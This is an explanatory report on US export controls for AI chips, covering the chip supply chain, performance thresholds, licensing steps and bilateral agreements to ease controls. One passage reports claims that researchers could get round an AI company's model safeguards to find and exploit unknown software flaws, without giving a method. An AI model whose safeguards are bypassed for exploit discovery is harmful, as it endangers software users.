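# Export controls on AI chips, and how bilateral agreements to streamline them work

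## What is controlled: AI chips and the supply chain that makes them

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission, or that set conditions on doing so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Exporters now also need a licence, meaning permission for a particular sale, to send such chips to many other countries.

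Since 2025 the United States has also signed memoranda and trade agreements in which it promises partner governments to ease, speed up, facilitate or coordinate these controls. Such a passage is a streamlining clause. Its value to a partner depends on which goods the controls cover, who makes them, and how US rules apply to factories abroad. Since 2026, US government documents have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) traces the change to Executive Order 14434.

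### One chip, from design to data centre

The H100, which the Californian company Nvidia launched in 2022, is an example of an AI chip. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that does many multiplications at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's data-centre GPUs as by far the most widely used chips for AI. The researchers compared the best chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel (all American) year by year and found that AMD and Intel were catching up, but not fast enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, had 5.3% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025, and they cite a forecast that this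 will fall to 2.2% in 2027.

An H100 contains 80 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand, so designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three firms sell most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. BIS briefly restricted sales of this software to China in 2025. It told EDA firms that they needed licences, then dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

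The finished design goes to a factory that uses many specialised machines. The most demanding is the lithography scanner, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV scanners. Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch them away and inspect the result. The largest makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own export controls on chipmaking equipment.

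The H100 is made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC's share of the world foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan 3.9% and the American GlobalFoundries 3.2% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These shares cover every kind of contract-made chip, including cheap ones for power supplies and televisions, so they understate TSMC's hold on the advanced processes that AI chips need. SMIC's sales grew 20% in a single quarter, yet China's three biggest foundries together held 8.5% of the market, down from about 9.7% in 2022. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, attributes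 the decline to China adding capacity mostly in older processes while new demand has gone to advanced ones (聯合新聞網, *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*, 2026).

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. The H100 therefore sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory chips piled up and wired together vertically. Three companies dominate the HBM market. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron of the United States took 18%, according to rounded figures in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had held 58% one quarter earlier, so the ranking can change quickly. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. Counterpoint Research, whose estimates appear in The Korea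 Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), expects that share to slip as the Korean firms begin supplying the newest generation of HBM, HBM4.

Packaging joins processor and memory on a single base. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, using a process called CoWoS, and specialist packagers such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do the rest. Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, typically with eight GPUs each. The largest, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese, though many of their plants are elsewhere. The American firms Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. The servers go into data centres, whose biggest operators are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers in other countries can rent the computing power over the internet without obtaining the chips. BIS left such rentals largely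 unrestricted until its rule of November 2026.

### Why a few firms make the chain controllable

A government can more easily keep a product from a rival when few companies can make it. A single Dutch ministry can decide where every EUV scanner goes, and a rule that binds TSMC covers nearly all the advanced AI chips made outside China. Few companies can make these products because of the cost and accumulated skill required. A leading factory costs more than $20 billion, and each new generation of chips has driven some firms out. GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the smallest transistors in 2018, and the Japanese lithography makers Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV scanner to market.

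Many of the remaining suppliers are foreign partly because of American business decisions. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985 under pressure from Japanese competitors. Korean firms later overtook the Japanese, and Micron is now the last large American producer. Chip companies also found it more profitable to design chips and pay someone else to manufacture them, and TSMC, founded in 1987, grew by doing that manufacturing. The supply chain still crosses national borders. ASML is Dutch, but it builds the light source for its EUV scanners in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013.

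BIS uses this interdependence to extend its authority abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item made in another country comes under US controls if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened such a rule in 2020 to stop foundries anywhere from using American tools to make chips for Huawei. Almost every advanced factory contains American machines and every advanced design passes through American software, so such a rule can reach nearly all leading chips. The rule does not give BIS inspectors in Hsinchu or Eindhoven, so the United States still needs other governments to cooperate on information and enforcement on the ground, which gives those governments bargaining power.

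Since January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used foundries and packagers to help enforce the controls. When one of them exports a logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives ways to rebut that presumption. A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorised, can attest to the chip's performance. Alternatively, an approved packager, or the foundry if it packages the chip outside China and other embargoed countries, can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has more than twice that number. BIS uses the presumption because a Chinese company working through a front company can lie about a chip's purpose but cannot easily hide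 its size from the factory making it. BIS restricted some of these ways to rebut the presumption in November 2026.

The concentrated supply chain also gives other countries leverage over the United States. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which chipmakers and their suppliers need, and the dispute over EDA software ended with each side easing a restriction in exchange. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that controls can protect a technical lead for long. They cite Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution but failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is limited because an EUV scanner is harder to copy than a spinning frame, but it suggests that controls delay competitors, and for longer when the product is harder to imitate.

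### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS does not control chips by brand name. It uses a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP), and defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which makes two operations and accounts for the 2 in the formula. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it keeps a manufacturer from raising or lowering the score by quoting speed in a different format. For example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together.

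For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut. Half of 1,979 is about 990. Since 990 already equals 2 × MacTOPS, MacTOPS is about 495, and

TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840,

or roughly 16,000. Press reports on the November 2026 rule point to the same number: The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips.

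BIS adds a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors). Without it, a company could stay under a TPP limit by selling small, efficient chips and letting the customer wire many together. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

The EAR sorts goods into numbered categories, and AI chips belong to 3A090, which has three parts. A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. 3A090.b covers weaker chips, with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both parts if their TPP is below 4,800.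 3A090.c covers HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, HBM2 generally falls below this limit and all newer standards exceed it. Category 4A090 extends the controls to servers and other computers that contain the chips.

These limits divide Nvidia's data-centre chips as follows. The scores are for dense calculation, and "case by case" means that officials weigh each application without presuming they will refuse it.

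| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Performance density | Under 3A090 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 56,000 | over 30 | above the .a limits | presumption of denial |
| H200 | 16,000 | 19 | above the .a limits | case by case since January 2026 |
| H100 | 16,000 | 19 | above the .a limits | case by case since January 2026 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | below both sets of limits | licence needed by a separate BIS order of 2025 |
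| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | below both sets of limits | no licence under 3A090 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | below both sets of limits | no licence under 3A090 |

The lower rows show chips that Nvidia designed for China around the published limits. Each falls just under a different limit: the H20 is 32 points under the TPP floor of 2,400, the L20 is slightly under the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 is 56 points under the 1,600 floor.

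Another weakness of TPP is that it measures calculation and ignores memory, although a model answering users' questions often spends much of its time waiting for data. The H20 was good for that job because it combined a modest TPP with fast HBM, and BIS required a licence for it separately from the 3A090 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, added memory to the test. An application to sell a chip to China gets case-by-case review only if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must certify several further conditions. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits.

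That change matters more than any redrawing of the 3A090 limits would have. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that before the change, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best Nvidia chip that China could buy. With the H200 available, the ratio falls to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 limits. These figures describe what the rules permit, and they match China's actual access only if smuggling is negligible and China has no equivalent chips of its own. The second condition looks doubtful for the H200, which the same researchers rate only marginally above Huawei's Ascend 910C.

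### How the controls grew, 2022 to 2024

Before 2022, Washington mainly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei, by putting them on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence. On 7 October 2022, BIS began controlling exports of advanced chip technology to China as a whole. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary from that week, describes new categories for advanced chips and computers, limits on supplying Chinese chip factories and supercomputers, and wider foreign direct product rules, all confined to China and a few other highly controlled destinations. The 2022 limits covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600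 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule by slowing the connection between chips. The A800 and H800, which it made for China, had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second but otherwise nearly matched the banned A100 and H100. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. Chinese suppliers also adjusted to the rule. CXMT reportedly recalculated the features of its memory chips so that they fell outside it.

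In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the connection test with tests of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The new tests brought the A800 and H800 under control. Because BIS was worried about chips travelling on to China, the rule also extended the licence requirements to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the EAR, which groups destinations by the risk they pose. These countries include the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Armenia. Friendly governments with plans for large data centres now needed American permission, and from 2025 several of them went to Washington to negotiate for it.

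In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls further up the supply chain. It controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, added restrictions on packaging equipment and placed 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also created two new foreign direct product rules. Two Korean companies make most HBM, so the update limited what they could sell.

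The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has broadened its stated purpose for the controls over time. It described the 2023 revisions as "restricting China’s ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". By December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry. These goals are much broader, since they cover commercial chatbots and civilian chip factories. They are also in tension with the decision to let China buy H200s. BIS justifies that decision as securing American leadership in AI, and supporters argue that Chinese companies should keep depending on American products. Critics answer that China will take the chips and keep building its own.

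Since 2024, US policy has swung between tighter and looser controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers for chip sales. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books until November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, pursued "in fits and starts". This inconsistency gives partner governments a reason to want a written promise.

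### The kinds of agreement governments use

A treaty, the most formal kind of agreement, binds its members under international law, and the US president can ratify one only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Governments rarely use treaties for export controls, partly because the lists of controlled goods change every year or so. Even the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, is a political commitment that each member carries out under its own law. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block decisions. This is a large part of why the United States now pursues chip controls with one or two partners at a time.

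Trade agreements are also binding, but they become so in different ways. Congress passed a law implementing the 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada. The agreements on reciprocal trade that the Trump administration signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 are executive agreements, which a president concludes without a vote in Congress. Executive agreements are quicker to make and easier for a later president to abandon.

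A memorandum of understanding records what two governments intend to do and is normally not binding. Whether it binds them depends more on its wording than its title. American and British lawyers read "shall" and "agree" as signs of an obligation, and write "intend to" or "will seek to" when they want to avoid one. Negotiators like memoranda because officials can finish one in weeks, often in time for a state visit, and because neither side has to take it to a legislature.

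A joint statement is even less formal. Two leaders or ministers issue it at the end of a meeting to announce what they discussed and plan to do. Sometimes each government also publishes its own fact sheet describing the outcome. The two fact sheets do not always match. The partner government may write that "the United States will facilitate chip exports", while the American version is vaguer.

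## How an export licence works, and which steps a government can ease

A promise to "facilitate chip exports" matters only if it changes the procedure an exporter has to follow. For example, an imaginary data-centre company in Jordan orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which a contractor in Taiwan has already built into 125 servers of eight chips each. Before shipping, the exporter has to work out whether US rules cover the chips, how the rules classify them, where they are going and who will use them.

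### Whether the rules cover the chips

Goods come under the EAR if they are in the United States or were made there. TSMC made these chips in Taiwan, so they could reach Jordan without meeting either condition. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product also comes under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few heavily embargoed countries.

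If that test doesn't cover a product, a foreign direct product rule still may. The version for AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended through its *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025, has a product test and a destination test. Nearly all leading chips, including the H100, meet the product test. The destination test is now easy to meet too, because BIS kept its worldwide scope when it scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can ease this step by exempting goods made in countries with equivalent controls, as it has for some chipmaking machines, but that doesn't help a buyer in Jordan.

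The exporter then classifies the goods. The H100s belong in category 3A090.a and the servers in 4A090. Companies normally classify their own products, but one that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must answer within 14 days. The answer cannot change the existing limits. BIS can raise them by publishing a new rule, but the change would apply to every country at once, so it is a clumsy way to favour one partner.

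A company can also ask for an advisory opinion on how the rules apply to its plans, and such opinions can shape a whole industry. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centres outside China could therefore rent controlled chips to Chinese customers. BIS sharply narrowed that position in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion had lasted almost 18 years, but nothing in it obliged BIS to maintain it.

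### Where the chips are going, and who will use them

Jordan is in country group D:4, which lists countries of concern for missile technology. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips of this class to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). So the Jordanian order needs a licence. The same order for Germany, an A:5 country, would not need one on grounds of destination. For Malaysia, it would depend on the buyer, because companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports.

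The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ease a destination requirement by publishing a rule that changes a country's position, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Moving a country to a better group can also change which exceptions are available and how officials review applications. The government can tighten requirements just as easily. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five named in November after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

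The department that issues a rule does not always decide what is in it. When BIS, which is part of Commerce, announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its issue. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A partner country that has negotiated only with Commerce may therefore have a promise from a department that does not control the decision.

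Some requirements depend on the customer instead of the country. If the German buyer's ultimate parent company were in China, Macau or another D:5 country, the exporter would need a licence. Exporters must also check the Entity List. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added no one to that list since October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap since 2008. A buyer's absence from the list is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it used to be.

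The exporter also has to find out who will rent the computing power. Wherever the data centre is, the exporter needs a licence if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The 1,000 H100s total about 15.8 million TPP, so the Jordanian company would exceed that threshold if it rented all of them to a Chinese firm.

A government can ease the customer checks by approving particular buyers in advance. These buyers, which BIS calls validated end users, can receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to decide on a candidate, not counting time spent waiting for more information, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee. Adding a buyer takes a unanimous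 vote, but removing one takes only a majority. Samsung and SK hynix learned in September 2025 that their Chinese plants would lose this status at the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also leave a requirement in the regulations and announce that it will not enforce it. It did this with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which confused exporters. The rule had moved the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into a different part of the EAR, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS did not clarify that it was still enforcing it until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). During the previous year, a company that assumed the older requirement was no longer enforced could have broken the law.

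### Whether an exception applies

A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence. BIS creates and removes exceptions by rule, and attaches conditions to them. In November 2026 it deleted two exceptions that covered AI chips (Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance) and an approval scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

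The Low Processing Performance exception was meant for small orders. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies send more than 24 million TPP under this exception without a licence, so the Jordanian order would have fitted under the limit. BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, but it is for companies that make chips and servers, not data centres that buy finished chips.

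### The application and the review

The exporter therefore has to apply through BIS's online system. For AI chips, it must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which the two companies may make conditional on approval, according to the regulations at CustomsMobile. This is one reason chips can take so long to arrive after governments reach an agreement. They may announce that a country will receive 100,000 chips, but officials have nothing to approve until a buyer has a contract.

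The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks at the item, its proposed use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. It can send someone to check the buyer before licensing, but seldom does. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 54 such checks, about one for every 560 applications, and 1,786 after delivery. Officials therefore judge a new data-centre company mostly on paper, so it helps if a partner government can vouch for the company.

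The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications, under an executive order President Clinton signed in 1995. BIS has nine days to refer an application to them or settle it another way, and the departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president.

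The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* allows 90 days for the whole process. This limit excludes time spent on some steps, including checks on the buyer and requests for assurances from the buyer's government. If the deadline passes without a decision, the exporter still has no licence and no right to ship. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies reviewing applications had trouble sharing information and did not consult each other enough.

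A review policy tells officials which way to lean. A&O Shearman lists the current policies for AI chips:

- Officials presume that they will approve applications for D:1 and D:4 countries and the UAE, so the Jordanian company starts with an advantage.
- They decide case by case on certain less powerful chips for China and Macau, such as the H200.
- They presume that they will deny other applications for D:5 countries and Macau.

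A presumption does not settle an application or move it up the queue. Officials can also become stricter or more lenient without any change in the published policy. BIS says that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The first period was much longer, but not nearly long enough to explain the difference.

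An approved licence names the parties and caps the quantity. It usually also carries conditions, such as a ban on resale. Some conditions have little to do with security. Tom's Hardware reports that permissions for Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras to ship to the UAE and Saudi Arabia required buyers to match their spending, dollar for dollar, with investment in the United States. Officials have to negotiate terms like these case by case, which slows the process that the agreements were supposed to speed up. BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence after issuing it, under the part of the EAR titled *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

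### How long it takes

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In its annual report, BIS calls this expeditious because the average was below 90 days and close to the 60 days of 2024, even though the year included a 43-day government shutdown. BIS was faster in fiscal year 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 applications, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

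These averages cover everything BIS licenses, including lasers and laboratory equipment. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain.

Companies describe much longer waits. More than half of the technology exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* put their average review above 180 days, and nearly a third above 300. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (August 2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. In that survey, 56% of companies said comparable applications took one to three months before the current administration. Only 30% believed that BIS follows its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

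Companies with a stuck application have more reason to answer such surveys, and chip firms are heavily represented among the CSIS respondents, so the typical wait is probably shorter than the surveys suggest. Still, the official average does not refute the survey results, because it covers only applications that BIS has processed. An application that has sat undecided for two years adds nothing to the average, so the average would improve if BIS stopped deciding its hardest cases.

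Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about this in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. She wanted to know how many applications BIS had received and how many it had processed, since the difference would show whether the backlog was growing. She also cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, was holding up applications while he reviewed the paperwork himself.

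BIS has also lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, Tom's Hardware reports. Warren's letter gives a similar figure, but for the whole Commerce Department. GAO examined the bureau's resources from 2013 to 2024 and found that it had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but that money would pay mainly for investigators. Unless BIS hires more licensing officers, promising one partner quick answers will probably delay answers to everyone else.

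### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department already offers faster licence review to some American sellers. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to get other countries to buy American AI systems instead of Chinese ones. On 1 April 2026 the department invited groups of companies to propose complete packages by 30 June. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists the benefits: expedited review of export licences, priority for federal financing, and a place among the packages the government promotes abroad. The firm considers faster review especially attractive because of the reported backlog.

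Each package has to contain everything from chips and data systems to AI models, security and finished applications. An American company must lead the group. A proposal meets the requirement for American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company that supplies the model. Chinese companies cannot join, and the package cannot include a Chinese model, even one that is free to download. The package can include some Chinese hardware, but the group has to declare it.

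The programme would help the Jordanian buyer only if its supplier belonged to a chosen group. The exporter would still need a licence, and officials would apply the same review policy and could still refuse, but they would get to the application sooner. A partner government cannot itself apply, although Commerce may relax the American content and ownership rules for a foreign company whose package serves only its home country.

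### What can be eased, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks each kind of easing by how much of the procedure it removes.

| What the government does | Who does it, and how | What the exporter gains | How easily someone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an advisory opinion | BIS, in reply to a question | More certainty about existing rules | Easily, with a new opinion or rule |
| Speeds up the queue | Commerce, by instructing its staff | An earlier answer, which may be no | Very easily, without publishing anything |
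| Grants a licence with a quota | BIS, after review by State, Defense and Energy | A fixed number of chips for a named buyer | Easily before delivery, hardly at all afterwards |
| Changes the review policy | BIS, by rule | Better odds for a whole class of applications | By another rule, or informally by stricter decisions |
| Lists an approved end user | Four departments by unanimous vote, then a BIS rule | Repeated shipments to one buyer without separate licences | By majority vote and another rule |
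| Stops enforcing a requirement | BIS, by announcement | Shipments without a licence, with some legal doubt | Very easily, by another announcement |
| Writes a licence exception | BIS, by rule | Shipments without a licence for anyone who meets the conditions | By another rule |
| Moves a country to a better group | BIS, by rule, usually after a decision higher up | No licence for most buyers there, and often more exceptions | By another rule, at some diplomatic cost |

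A stronger measure can be easier to reverse. A licence covers only one sale, but once the Jordanian company has its 1,000 chips, Washington cannot easily get them back. Moving to a better country group brings a much broader benefit, but a country could lose that status before its first data centre is built. A partner that expects American policy to change may therefore reasonably prefer a few large licences now to a better status later.

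### Letters that bind a single company

BIS can also tighten controls for one company without publishing a rule. Under the EAR, it can inform the company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or country. The requirement starts when the company receives this "is informed" letter. BIS used such letters in 2025 to restrict exports of the H20 and chip-design software.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this method to AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, about two of its most advanced products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.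 Press reports said an American company had told officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that his second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Fable 5 still needed a licence. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. S&P Global later called the reversal partial, but the last letter covers both models.

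The order's legal basis was new in two ways. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). Commerce also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised for years that such use was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Because Lutnick withdrew the order so soon, a court may never settle the question.

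Kessler told a House committee in July that BIS does not need State, Defense and Energy to approve such letters. This makes them much faster than licences and removes the stage at which a department friendly to a particular ally might object. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were increasingly replacing public rules. In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A streamlining clause that covers chips would not have helped them. BIS has since widened the method, and its November rule includes a new power to tell companies individually that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places.

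### What Congress allows

BIS gets most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary court review. BIS could therefore put its November 2026 rule into force on the day it was published and invite comments afterwards. It can ease controls just as quickly, and so can a new administration reverse the change. A foreign company that loses an exception has little chance of getting it back in an American court.

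The Act sets some limits. It requires licences for many goods going to countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, and Congress must receive notice before BIS issues certain licences for them. It also forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing a licence. In August 2025, BIS approved sales of the H20 to China on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the fee ban might apply, as might the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. Conditions that require investment in the United States may be easier to defend, because they bring no money directly to the government.

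The law also addresses delay, though without much force. *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, an amendment that Meeks (2026) offered to a House bill in June 2026, quotes the existing duty to make licensing decisions "in an expeditious manner" and to tell applicants where their applications stand. Congress has had more success in getting information. A law of August 2025 requires BIS to report every year on its checks of end users and on licence applications that involve the Entity List and the Military End User List, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains. Committees can use these reports in hearings, but the committees do not vote on individual licences.

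Congress can write a particular easing into law or forbid it, and no later BIS rule could override that law. But such laws are difficult to pass. The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit authority over computing rented through the internet. BIS had asked for it, and members of both parties supported it. WilmerHale notes that it had still not become law when BIS claimed part of that authority anyway in November 2026. A president who wanted an easing could also veto a bill to block it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

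## What a streamlining clause says and what it can change in law

When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it planned to negotiate chip access country by country and set export levels in bilateral agreements, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. But the later agreements with Armenia, the European Union, Japan, Sweden and Malaysia contain no export allowance for chips, and in several of them the partner commits to more on export controls than the United States does.

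### Armenia: a better status as a goal

Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors at the White House on 8 August 2025. 1lurer's *Memorandums of Understanding signed* (2025) reproduces the text. One purpose is "to work towards achieving the necessary conditions required to elevate Armenia's assessed status" under US export controls. The two governments will work towards those conditions, but Washington does not promise to bring them about or to raise Armenia's status. The memorandum does not list the conditions or name anyone to judge when Armenia has met them. The EAR has no category called "assessed status". The closest equivalent is a country group, and in August 2025 Armenia's group put it among the countries for which exporters needed a licence.

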